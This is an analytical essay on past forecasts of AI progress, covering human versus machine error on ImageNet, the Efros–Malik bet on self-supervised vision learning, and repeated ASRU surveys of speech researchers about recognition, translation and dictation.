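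One annotator trained himself on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. His error rate was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second annotator, with less practice, labelled 280 images and got about 12% wrong.

GoogLeNet and Karpathy made different mistakes. About 21% of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% involved photographs altered with a filter. Karpathy made no errors on small or thin objects. Of his roughly 76 errors, 46 came from fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 breeds of dog, or from forgetting that a category was on the list. Without those 46, his error rate would have been about 2%.

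Karpathy predicted that people would "soon" be able to beat the best programs only with significant effort, expertise and time. This came true about five months later, in February 2015, when Microsoft announced an error rate of 4.94%, which it described as the first to beat people at the task. The announcement overstated the difference, because Karpathy's own error rate of 5.1% has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way and comes from only one person.

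When machines reached "human accuracy" depends heavily on which humans you compare them with. AI Impacts had five untrained people try the task on Karpathy's web page. Their median error was 19%, which AlexNet had already beaten in 2012. Karpathy estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%.

| Human standard | Error rate | When programs reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 (15.3%) |
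| Karpathy, after practice | 5.1% | February 2015 (4.94%) |
| Group of dedicated experts (Karpathy's estimate) | about 3% | 2016 (about 3%) |

A forecast made just before AlexNet did fairly well against these dates. In June 2012, three MIT researchers wrote in *Throwing Down the Visual Intelligence Gauntlet* (Tan, Leibo and Poggio, 2012) that it was "not unimaginable" for computers to match people on PASCAL and a similar data set within a decade. This wording committed them to very little, and they noted that nobody had measured human performance on either data set. But they were right about the direction of progress, whereas Karpathy's ceiling from the year before was wrong.

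Tan and his colleagues also thought such scores would be a poor measure of intelligence. They expected copying principles of the brain's visual system to be a better approach. One of their examples was recognising that someone is drinking. They argued that a program might find the hand, the cup and the mouth without knowing that drinking means bringing liquid to the mouth, or that there are other ways to do it.

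### The photograph of the scale

Karpathy made the same kind of argument at greater length in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), which he published in October 2012, the month of the ImageNet workshop. The essay is about a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama secretly presses a foot on the scale from behind. People in the background are laughing.

Karpathy listed what a viewer has to work out to get the joke. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. The few white pixels under the man are a scale. A foot pressing on a scale raises the reading. The man can't see the foot, he probably cares about his weight, and the number will soon confuse him. The onlookers know all this and find it funny. It is funnier because presidents don't usually do such things. Vision research at the time produced labels and boxes, and Karpathy could not see how to build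 on that to make a computer understand the joke, or even how to collect data about how scales work. He concluded that the field was "very, very far" from its goal.

This argument lists the abilities a machine lacks and concludes that success is far off because each must be supplied. The list was accurate and remained so for years. In 2017, when the classification error had fallen to about 3%, Li and Deng ended their talk with what appears to be the same photograph. Under the heading "What Lies Ahead", they moved from labels such as "person" and "scale" to a note that one man wants to play a prank.

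The weak step in the argument is the assumption that each part needs its own solution. Karpathy doubted that the answer was "lots more data from images, video, maybe text" and a clever learning algorithm, and suspected that a machine might need a body and years of experience in the world. Flamingo, which DeepMind presented in 2022, came close to the approach he doubted. It joins a language model to an image network that had learned to match pictures with captions, according to the Yale lecture *Flamingo* (Azerbayev, 2023), which uses Karpathy's photograph as its motivating example. DeepMind trained the connecting layers to predict text, using web pages that mix words and pictures, 1.8 billion captioned images and 27 million short videos.

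A system trained on a body of text can learn from it both how scales work and that people worry about their weight, so nobody has to build a separate component for each. Karpathy was right that getting data in a suitable form would be a central problem, but much of the data turned out to be ordinary writing.

Karpathy's list also put the people in a hallway, but according to the photograph's caption, which *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) reproduces, they were in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. This small mistake counts against the argument because he got the joke anyway, so at least one item on the list wasn't necessary.

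The essay doesn't predict a date, so its timing is hard to judge. "Very, very far" was probably too pessimistic if it meant many decades, but about right if it meant ten years. The photograph is no longer a very useful test, because the explanation of the joke has been online since 2012 and a model may have learned it from there.

*HumorDB* (2024) tests models more broadly, with many funny photographs, cartoons and sketches. Some come in pairs that differ only by a small edit that removes the joke, so a model can't succeed just by recognising the general type of picture. Models that combined vision and language did better than models trained on images alone, but they did worse than people and had particular trouble with abstract sketches. Even when they correctly classified a picture as funny, their attention was often not on the part that made it funny. This last finding is weaker evidence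 than the gap in scores, because attention maps show only roughly what a model is using.

### What the pessimists still had right

Karpathy warned in his 2014 analysis that abstract depictions might be harder for programs to master than filters or rotated images. The trouble programs had with sketches in *HumorDB*, ten years later, is consistent with that warning. The kind of mistake also matters. In *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, the blogger Kolbeinn Karlsson points out that a person who fails on ImageNet usually picks the wrong breed of dog, whereas programs have mistaken a king crab for a strawberry and a salt shaker for hairspray. An error rate counts these mistakes equally, but they are very different to someone deciding whether to let a program drive a car.

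Karpathy also complained in 2012 that vision research consisted of disconnected systems for separate tasks. General models have since connected the tasks, though they are less accurate than specialist programs. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth. None came close to the best specialist programs on any task. Part of the gap arises because most of these models can answer only in text and can't draw an outline directly, so the researchers also compared them with specialist programs working under the same restrictions. The models named here are well behind those of late 2026, so the gap may have changed a lot.

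Abilities also arrived in an unexpected order. Tan and his colleagues had imagined a loose hierarchy of visual tasks, from easy perceptual ones to abstract ones, which implied that a machine able to discuss a joke would have mastered basic perception long before. But *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports failures on the kind of test that clinicians use to find visual problems in patients, and *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) reports similar trouble with things that people notice at a glance.

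One possible reason is that a model can often answer a question about a picture without using much of the image. For example, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana even with the image covered. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures this kind of guessing and controls how each question is phrased. Guessing also makes it harder to tell how much of Karpathy's list a model has worked out from the pixels when it explains why a photograph is funny.

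## Learning without labels: the wager of 2014

AlexNet and R-CNN both depended on ImageNet's human labels. Several leading neural network researchers thought this reliance would be temporary. They had backed deep learning when most of the field had not, so their forecasts show whether people who picked the right method also foresaw how it would develop.

### Three ways to train a network

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. If a person has labeled a photograph "cat" and the network predicts "dog", training adjusts the weights to make "cat" more likely next time.

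Unsupervised pre-training adds an earlier stage that needs no labels. For example, a network called an autoencoder might compress a picture of 1,000 pixels into 50 numbers and then rebuild the picture from them. It can do this well only if the 50 numbers capture regularities in the pictures, such as the fact that edges tend to continue. An engineer then trains the same layers further on a small labelled set, a step called fine-tuning.

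Self-supervised learning trains a network on questions whose answers are already in the unlabelled data. If a program deletes "milk" from "the cat drank the milk" and the network has to predict the missing word, the original sentence supplies the answer. Nobody needs the guess itself, but the network has to learn something about cats and drinking to guess well. Researchers often count this as a form of unsupervised learning because nobody labels the data.

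### What leading researchers expected

Unsupervised pre-training started the revival of deep networks. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) recounts that before 2006 researchers generally believed such networks were too hard to train. Hinton's group then trained them one layer at a time before using any labels, with each layer learning to model the output of the layer below. In 2011 unsupervised methods also won two contests in transfer learning, where a program has to apply what it learned on one task to another.

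By 2013 the evidence for an unsupervised training stage had weakened. Bengio acknowledged that with very large labelled data sets, networks sometimes did just as well without it, but he still devoted much of his article to learning the structure of data without labels.

His clearest prediction was that networks would need many times more weights. He thought that understanding the world as well as a person does must take a lot of knowledge, and larger networks kept giving better results. He was right, though he also worried about diminishing returns. In one experiment, each unit added to a network removed fewer training errors than the last, and he thought the computing power needed might grow much faster than the network.

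Some of his other proposals also look good now. One was conditional computation, in which a network learns to switch off the parts it doesn't need for a given input. Some large language models now do a version of this. Another was to train a network to predict any part of the data from any other part, which is close to the fill-in-the-blank training that later became common. He considered the most ambitious goal to be "disentangling", which meant representing the causes of an image, such as the lighting and an object's shape, with separate numbers. The label-free methods that eventually caught up in vision did so without solving it.

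These were research proposals without dates or probabilities, and an article with so many was likely to include a few that worked. He also suggested, for example, that quantum hardware might help with sampling. In a 2015 review for Nature, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton again expected learning without labels to matter much more in the long run, but gave no date.

### The Google cat experiment

The best-known test of unsupervised learning came in 2012, when researchers at Google and Stanford trained a network with about a billion connections on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The frames had no labels, but one unit came to respond strongly to cat faces, and others to human faces and bodies. After further training with labels, the network sorted images into 22,000 ImageNet categories with 15.8% accuracy, a relative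 improvement of about 70% over the previous best result.

That figure is well below AlexNet's, but AlexNet had only 1,000 categories to choose from and five guesses per image. The main weakness was the amount of computation required. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, remarked that the experiment had taken a million CPU hours "to discover just three objects". A few months after the experiment, AlexNet won its contest with supervised training on two gaming cards. The 15.8% also depended on labels in the final stage, so it was evidence that unlabelled images could help, but not that they could replace labelled ones.

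### One gelato

R-CNN surprised Alexei Efros, a vision researcher at Berkeley, because pre-training on ImageNet had improved detection on PASCAL VOC even though the two datasets had very different labels. Efros wondered whether the labels had helped, or just the extra pictures. If only the pictures had helped, a network should be able to learn as much from them without the labels.

On 23 September 2014, Efros made a bet with Jitendra Malik, one of R-CNN's builders. Efros would win if, by 23 September 2015, a method existed that could "match or beat the performance of R-CNN" on PASCAL VOC detection without pre-training on any extra human annotations. Malik would then buy him a gelato with one scoop of chocolate and one of vanilla (Efros, 2023, *"The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!" (almost) 10 Years Later*).

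The bet is more precise than most forecasts of the period, since it names a system, a test and a day. But it doesn't specify which year's edition of PASCAL VOC counts, or whether a label-free method may use a bigger network than R-CNN's. It is also weak evidence of how confident Efros was, because the terms mention only what Malik would pay, and someone who thought he had a 20% chance of winning might happily accept them.

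Malik doesn't seem to have defended labels in general. In the lecture *Self-supervised Learning*, Kovashka (2024) attributes "Supervision is the opium of the AI researcher" to him and "The AI revolution will not be supervised" to Efros. If the attributions are right, the two disagreed mainly about how soon learning without labels would succeed.

### Two near misses in 2015

Efros worked on the problem himself, with Carl Doersch and Abhinav Gupta. They cut two square patches from the same photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first, such as above or to the lower right. Placing a cat's ear relative to its nose is easy only for someone who knows what cats look like.

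The network repeatedly learned shortcuts. Lines and textures that continued from one patch into the next revealed the patches' relative position, so the researchers left a gap between the patches and shifted them slightly at random. Camera lenses also bend colours by slightly different amounts, and the network learned to use the separation between green and magenta to determine where on the lens a patch had come from. One of the researchers' remedies was to replace two of the three colour channels with noise. With these changes, the network picked the right position about 38% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing, and people did about equally well.

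Doersch and colleagues then fine-tuned the network for detection on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC. It scored 46.3%, compared with 54.2% for R-CNN and 40.7% for a similar network with no pre-training. So pre-training on pictures alone gave about two fifths of the improvement that R-CNN got from pre-training on pictures with labels. The researchers thanked Malik in their acknowledgements "for putting gelato on the line".

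In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos* (2015), Wang and Gupta came closer to matching pre-training with labels. They tracked moving patches through 100,000 YouTube videos and trained a network to produce similar representations for the first and last views of each patch, because both probably showed the same object. To prevent the network from producing the same representation for everything, they also trained it to produce different representations for patches from different videos. On the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, three of these networks combined scored 52.0%, compared with 54.4% for three networks pre-trained on ImageNet's labels.

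Efros accepted that he had lost, although he could have tried to claim the gelato on this result. The three label-free networks together scored 52.0%, while a single ImageNet network scored 50.1% with R-CNN's usual training schedule. But combining three networks helps whether or not they learned from labels, and the single ImageNet network reached 52.3% with longer fine-tuning.

Soon afterwards, Doersch and colleagues passed R-CNN's score by applying the patch method to a bigger network with 16 layers, which reached 61.7% on the 2007 edition. They used a technique from November 2015, so the result came at least five weeks too late for the wager. It wouldn't have settled Efros's question anyway, since the same type of network scored 68.6% when it learned from ImageNet's labels.

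R-CNN's score soon became too easy to beat. *DSOD* (2017) presented a detector that was competitive with the leading systems of its day without any ImageNet pre-training. This satisfies the wording of the bet, but it is not evidence of what a network can learn from unlabelled pictures. It is more useful to compare two copies of the same detector, one pre-trained with labels and the other pre-trained without them.

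### Catching up in 2019

By that standard the bet was still unmet in early 2019. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) cited the gelato bet as a sign of how strong the hope had been, and said that it "remains unfulfilled" after several years. Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether more data would help, using up to 100 million unlabelled images. Their better method cut each picture into nine squares, shuffled them and trained a network to recover the order. It came very close to labelled pre-training on detection, but was far behind on classification when the researchers froze the learned features and trained only a simple classifier on them.

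Facebook's MoCo closed the gap in detection in November 2019. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, describe how it works:

1. Take two random crops of one photograph and change their colours slightly.
2. One network turns the first crop into a list of numbers, q. A second network turns the other crop into a list k₊.
3. Compare q with k₊ and with the lists for up to 65,536 crops of other photographs, which the program keeps in a queue.
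4. Adjust the first network so that q is closer to k₊ than to the rest.

The quantity that training reduces is

L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

where q·k measures how similar two lists are, the sum runs over k₊ and the whole queue, and τ is a constant that He and colleagues set to 0.07. The fraction is the probability the network gives to the right match. Because τ is small, modest differences in similarity matter a lot. A crop with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 300 times the weight of one with 0.5.

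The second network changes slowly, keeping 99.9% of its old weights after each training step and taking 0.1% from the first network, so the older lists in the queue remain comparable with the new ones. When the researchers instead copied all of the first network's weights at every step, training failed.

On the 2007 edition, a detector pre-trained with MoCo scored 74.9%, and one pre-trained with ImageNet's labels scored 74.4%. MoCo's lead was larger on a stricter measure that requires tighter boxes, at 50.1% to 42.7%. According to He and colleagues, no earlier label-free method had matched pre-training with labels on the standard measure. Ross Girshick, one of the designers of R-CNN, also helped design MoCo.

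*Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues, 2019) reported a slightly larger lead around the same time, though it compared networks of different designs.

| Work | PASCAL VOC edition | Pre-training without labels | Pre-training with ImageNet labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doersch and colleagues, 2015 | 2007 | 46.3% | 54.2% | −7.9 |
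| Wang and Gupta, 2015 (three networks) | 2012 | 52.0% | 54.4% | −2.4 |
| Goyal and colleagues, 2019 | 2007 | 69.2% | 70.5% | −1.3 |
| He and colleagues, November 2019 | 2007 | 74.9% | 74.4% | +0.5 |
| Hénaff and colleagues, 2019–2020 | 2007 | 76.6% | 74.7% | +1.9 |

The detectors improved over these years, so only the differences within each row are informative.

Learning without labels also still relied on human guidance. All but one of the label-free networks in the table learned from ImageNet's pictures, which people had selected to show particular objects. When Doersch and colleagues used random Flickr pictures instead, their score fell from 46.3% to 44.2%. MoCo did well when trained on a billion Instagram pictures, but its designers still had to decide which changes to a picture the network should ignore. Efros himself has since argued that this choice is a form of supervision.

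### Right direction, wrong year

MoCo arrived four years and two months after the deadline, a date error of −4. The field took a little over five years to do what Efros had predicted it would do in one. Malik won the bet, but it is usually safe to predict that an unsolved research problem will not be solved within a year.

Efros's guess about why R-CNN worked proved more accurate. With the methods of 2015, a network pre-trained without labels lost more than half the benefit of pre-training. With those of late 2019, it lost none of the benefit on this test, so the labels had been a convenient but unnecessary way to learn from the pictures.

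His broader expectation came true sooner in language than in vision. In 2019, he and colleagues noted that pre-training without labels was already highly successful in language models such as GPT and BERT, while pre-training with labels was still dominant in vision. They suggested that this was because text comes in separate words. A network that fills in a missing word can choose from a list, but a missing patch of an image could be filled in countless acceptable ways.

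Vision research has since moved the same way, though less completely. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, reports that DINOv2, which learns from images alone, did better on most benchmarks than systems such as OpenCLIP, which learn from captioned images. But systems that discuss images, such as Flamingo, still get much of their knowledge from human-written text. In 2023 Efros thought that learning from the natural world rather than text was "still at the beginning of the journey".

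The bet should count as a failed forecast, because the date was what Efros and Malik disagreed about. A laboratory that stopped using labelled images in 2014 because of the prediction would have had worse detectors for about five years, but the same prediction would have been excellent advice for a researcher choosing what to work on for the next decade.

Efros deserves more credit for predicting the right direction if his view was unusual. Bengio and other leaders of deep learning shared it, but R-CNN had just given vision researchers a good reason to think the opposite. Efros also helped make his prediction come true by co-writing one of the four papers on self-supervised learning at a major vision conference in 2015, which he describes as the first of their kind. Part of his success therefore reflects his own work, and is weaker evidence that he could predict a field he didn't work in.

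## Speech technology: surveys of the same field from 1997 to 2021

Surveys of speech researchers are a better record than the gelato bet, which covered the views of two people at one moment. Specialists at ASRU, a workshop on automatic speech recognition and understanding, answered the same questions five times in 24 years. The IEEE, a professional society for engineers, holds the workshop every two years. Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield ran the first survey there in 1997 and repeated it every six years, more recently with Ricard Marxer.

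### The questionnaire

Attendees at ASRU 1997 received a sheet of twelve statements, such as "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive". Next to each they wrote the year they expected it to become true, or an X for "never". *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that 45% of the 180 attendees returned the sheet in 1997, and 47% of 222 in 2003. The later surveys ran online. New statements in 2003, 2009 and 2015 brought the total to thirty, but the original twelve stayed the same.

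The 1997 answers were so gloomy that the attendees agreed not to publish them, fearing how funding agencies would react, and the results did not appear in print until 2005. That fear counts in the survey's favour, because it suggests that people gave their honest opinions even when these could hurt their funding.

Moore and Marxer give the median answer for each statement and appear to count "never" as later than any year. A late median can therefore reflect a large group of sceptics. In 2003, for example, 47% of respondents said that most speech recognisers would never abandon n-grams. The median was 2100, although the dates given by the other respondents averaged 2022. Averages can be even more misleading, because a few people gave absurd dates, such as the respondent in 2003 who expected speech research to become unnecessary in the year 10,000.

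Moore and Marxer misprint the 1997 result for automatic TV captions. They list the median as 2010 and also as three years after the survey, but 2010 is thirteen years after 1997. The year is probably right and the "+3" a mistake. Moore's 2005 paper gives a mean of 2031 for the same answers, but one answer was the year 3001, and without it the mean would be about 2018. The 2003 answers to this statement also had a mean of 2018, and their median was 2012, so a 1997 median of 2010 is plausible, while the 2000 implied by "+3" is not.

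### A moving horizon

The table combines the answers to the original twelve statements.

| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

The median predicted date was eighteen years later in the 2009 survey than in the 1997 survey, though only twelve years had passed. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future seemed "generally no nearer". One respondent had predicted this in 1997, answering every statement with "in 10 years" and adding that this answer had been "valid 25 years ago" and would stay valid for another 25.

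The median predicted date moved earlier only between 2009 and 2015. Moore and Marxer suggest that respondents had become more confident because Apple had launched its voice assistant Siri in 2011 and deep learning had started to improve speech recognition. Between 2015 and 2021 the median moved later again, by five years, although far fewer respondents answered "never".

The "never" column makes respondents look more pessimistic about the technology than they were. Two of the twelve statements, that speech research is no longer needed and that people buy keyboards because they are hoarse from talking to computers, drew about half of all the "never" answers in 2009. For the other ten statements, about 17% of answers were "never" in 2009 and 8% in 2015.

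The 2009 survey also showed no correlation between respondents' optimism and how long they had worked in the field, so that year's pessimism didn't come mainly from veterans disappointed by earlier failures or from newcomers who knew too little. This doesn't show whether more experienced respondents made more accurate predictions.

The 2021 figures are uncertain because only 21 people responded. "5% never", for example, means one person. Even if the 21 had been a random sample, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere between the sixth-earliest and sixth-latest answer. Few of the people asked replied, and sceptics may have been less likely to. Since most answers in the earlier surveys were anonymous, we cannot tell how much of the change between surveys came from individuals changing their minds and how much from different people taking part.

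These are the medians for eight statements, with the share of "never" answers in brackets.

| Statement | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
| A person can talk to a machine by phone for over ten minutes without realising it | 2050 (36%) | 2035 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Translating telephones connect people with no common language | 2040 (11%) | 2035 (0%) | 2034 (0%) |
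| Most recognisers have completely abandoned n-grams | 2045 (35%) | 2030 (9%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Most recognisers have completely abandoned hidden Markov models | 2033 (29%) | 2025 (9%) | 2025 (0%) |
| Voice recognition is commonly available at home | 2020 (10%) | 2022 (6%) | 2022 (0%) |
| Booking flights by talking to a machine on the phone is the norm | 2022 (37%) | 2032 (41%) | 2030 (5%) |
| People create most text by dictation | never (56%) | 2050 (21%) | 2050 (5%) |

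### Hidden Markov models and n-grams

A typical recogniser of 2009 looked for the sequence of words W that made this product as large as possible:

P(A | W) × P(W)

Here A is the recorded audio and W is a sequence of words. A hidden Markov model estimated P(A | W), the probability that someone saying those words would produce that audio. An n-gram model estimated P(W), the probability that someone would say those words.

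The hidden Markov model for the word "cat" is a chain of three states, one for each sound. The recogniser cuts the audio into slices of about ten milliseconds. With each slice, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and each state has its own probabilities for what a slice will sound like. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has only the audio and must infer them. "Markov" means the chance of moving on depends only on the current state. If the chance of staying is 0.8, the state lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 slices on average, or about 50 milliseconds. When a speaker drags out the vowel, the model stays in the middle state for longer.

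An n-gram model comes from counting. For n = 3, the probability of a word given the previous two is

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

Suppose "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in the training text, and "tea" follows it 300 times. The model gives "tea" a probability of 0.3 after "cup of". "Tee" sounds identical but hardly ever follows those words, so the recogniser writes "tea". The method fails when the important word is more than two words back. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the model predicts the verb from "the cabinet" alone, so it will tend to give "is" a higher probability than "are". Longer sequences would help, but a vocabulary of 30,500 words already allows 28 trillion sequences of three, and most of them never occur in any training text.

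Deep networks at first improved this design without replacing it. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that matched human transcribers on a test of telephone speech that year and still used both techniques. Its networks estimated which of several thousand hidden Markov states best fitted each slice of audio. An n-gram model then helped produce the 500 most likely transcripts, which neural language models and a larger n-gram model reranked. So one of the most striking advances in accuracy came before the change of method the survey asked about.

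The replacement was a network trained to go directly from audio to text. In the encoder-decoder design, one part turns the recording into lists of numbers and the other writes the transcript piece by piece, using the audio and what it has written so far. Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, used such networks to reach a 5.0% error rate on the telephone test with a delay of only one second.

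The exact year by which most recognisers had "completely abandoned" the old methods is hard to establish. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compared 86 systems from companies and universities. The most accurate used neural encoders and decoders, and the fast alternatives it describes are also neural. This suggests the switch had happened by 2025, at least among current systems. Older software probably survives in some call centres, and engineers can still add an n-gram model to a neural recogniser. If 2025 is the latest plausible date, the 2009 medians were at least 8 years too late for hidden Markov models and at least 20 years too late for n-grams.

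The 2015 respondents did better, but they had already seen several years of results from deep learning. They predicted the end of hidden Markov models for 2025 and of n-grams for 2030. They also expected deep networks to replace every major component of a speech system by 2022, though 20% said this would never happen.

### Did machines reach human accuracy?

Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with a human reference and calculate

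(S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the reference. If someone says "I was at home" and the machine writes "I was not at home", the error rate is 25%.

The standard test was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% for IBM's new system. The test recordings changed over the years, so these figures show only the rough trend. Extending the fall from 1995 to 2000 would have suggested that machines would reach 5.9% in about 2007, nine years before they did. Extrapolation worked well for Go, but it would have failed here because progress slowed after 2000. The slowdown may also explain why the respondents of 2003 and 2009 were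 more pessimistic than those of 1997.

In October 2016, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity. Its error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, its error rate was 11.0%, against 11.3%. They got the human figures by adding the test recordings to a transcription company's weekly workload without telling the transcribers it was a test. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the transcript. Earlier papers usually cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues could trace that number only to a "personal communication".

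IBM disagreed. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three experienced transcribers listen to the recordings several times and a senior one check their work. The best of them had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's system. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was close on Switchboard but "a distant dream" for CallHome. They also noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, which gave machines an unfair advantage.

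The survey asked about the average individual transcriber, which is a lower standard than IBM's, the best transcriber after checking. Before the senior transcriber's corrections, the three people's error rates averaged 5.7% on Switchboard and 7.9% on CallHome. By the survey's standard, IBM's system had already passed people on Switchboard's calls between strangers but was still clearly worse on CallHome's calls between relatives.

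Microsoft's later journal article had a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and its abstract limited the claim to cases with enough training data of the right kind. In August 2017 Microsoft matched the 5.1% human error rate that IBM had reported on Switchboard, and again announced parity.

Transcripts with equal error rates can still differ in quality. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed Microsoft's human and machine transcripts. Most of its tests showed no significant difference in the overall error rate, but people tended to leave words out, often fillers such as "uh-huh", while the machine tended to write the wrong word. On CallHome, the machine was 80% more likely than the transcribers to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or verb. Such an error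 usually matters more than a missing filler to a reader who wants to know what was said.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compared OpenAI's Whisper with professional transcribers on much more varied speech than Switchboard. The researchers took 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone calls and meetings and bought transcripts from five professional services. The four services that used only people were more accurate than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, which is close to a tie with so few recordings.

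Speech recognition systems still have more trouble with some speakers than these averages suggest. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, tested a variant of Whisper on thirteen young men with non-standard British accents. About 10% of the transcribed text was wrong, although the recordings were clear and had one speaker each. The best systems average about 4.4% errors on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison. Most of the wrong words changed the meaning, and the system also produced a transcript for 57 of 69 passages that the researchers could not make out. But the study had no separate group of human transcribers, so it doesn't show that an average person would have done better.

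The statement therefore has at least two defensible dates. If the test is Switchboard, the date is 2016 and the 2009 median of 2035 has a date error of +19. If the test is varied recordings, the date is about 2022 and the error is +13. Someone who requires equal accuracy for every accent could say that the statement hasn't come true yet, in which case the error will be at most +9. The 2021 respondents evidently rejected the claims of 2016 and 2017, since their median was 2030. In January 2016, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, predicted parity within three years. Microsoft announced it nine months later, but a laboratory that chooses both the test and the human benchmark can strongly influence when such a forecast comes true.

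The 1997 respondents were the most accurate on this question, with a median of 2020. After twelve more years of experience, the field's answer was 2035, which was less accurate whichever date is taken as correct.

### Translating telephones and convincing voices

Speech translation requires recognising the words, translating them and speaking the result. Recognition errors carry over into the later steps, so it was reasonable in 2009 to expect translating telephones to arrive later than accurate recognition. The median forecast for translating telephones was 2040.

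A basic translating telephone arrived much sooner. According to Moore's online timeline, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Microsoft launched Skype Translator in December 2014 and opened its preview to everyone in May 2015. Under the statement's wording, such telephones need only "allow two people across the globe to speak to each other", which Skype Translator did for a few languages. On this reading, the 2009 median was 26 years too late.

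Many specialists must have had something better in mind, because their median in 2015 was still 2035, although Skype Translator was already available. The survey had a separate statement for translation as good as a human interpreter's, which they put in 2050. Huang again expected faster progress and said in 2015 that machines would translate speech as well as people by 2020. The 2021 respondents didn't think this had happened, since their median was 2036. Even if useful telephone translation began only in 2026, the 2009 forecast would be fourteen years too late.

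The median prediction for the ten-minute telephone conversation was 2050 in the 1997, 2003 and 2009 surveys. Respondents apparently used 2050 to mean "very far off", and it was a popular round number in the other answers too. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that made phone calls in a natural voice, and critics objected that it could deceive people. Those calls were short and limited to narrow tasks, such as booking a table. Since then, language models have done well in text-based conversation tests, and synthetic voices have become hard to tell from real ones. The statement requires only that such a conversation be possible, so it has very probably come true by 2026, a date error of at least +24 years.

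### What people chose to use

Automatic flight booking by telephone shows a different kind of mistake, one that better speech recognition would not have prevented. The median respondent in 1997 expected it to be the norm by 2007, but travellers switched to websites, where they can compare times and prices on a screen. By 2015 the median had moved back to 2032 and 41% answered "never". Several respondents explained that the web was more convenient for this task. The date error is at best −19 years for the 1997 median and at best −4 years for the 2009 median, which was 2022.

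Dictation has a similar history. At the 1997 workshop, many attendees were sure that most new computers would come with dictation software, but wondered how many people would use it. Microsoft included speech recognition in Windows Vista in January 2007, and in 2016 Stanford researchers reported that it was faster than typing. Yet when Moore and two other colleagues surveyed members of the public that year, most users preferred to type, citing accuracy, privacy and the need for an internet connection. One specialist pointed out in 2015 that many people also find it hard to compose clear sentences aloud. Most of the 2009 respondents thought dictation would never produce most text, and so far it has not.

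Moore took this statement and five others from books by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, so readers can compare one famous optimist with the specialists.

| Statement | Kurzweil | Specialists in 2009 | Specialists in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by dictation | 2009 | never | 2050 |
| Telephones have answering machines that converse with callers | 2000s | 2020 | 2030 |
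| Most routine business takes place with a virtual person | 2009 | 2060 | 2070 |
| Translating telephones connect people with no common language | 2000s | 2040 | 2034 |
| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and speech | 2019 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Pocket-sized listening machines for people with hearing loss are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |

Kurzweil was far too early about what most people would do. His dates were at least 17 years too early for dictation and for virtual business partners, and at least seven years too early for gesture and speech. But he was closer than the specialists on translating telephones. He was five years too early, if "2000s" means by the end of 2009, while they were 26 years too late. The last row is uncertain because Moore's timeline lists Kurzweil's "listening machines for the deaf" under 2009, not 2019.

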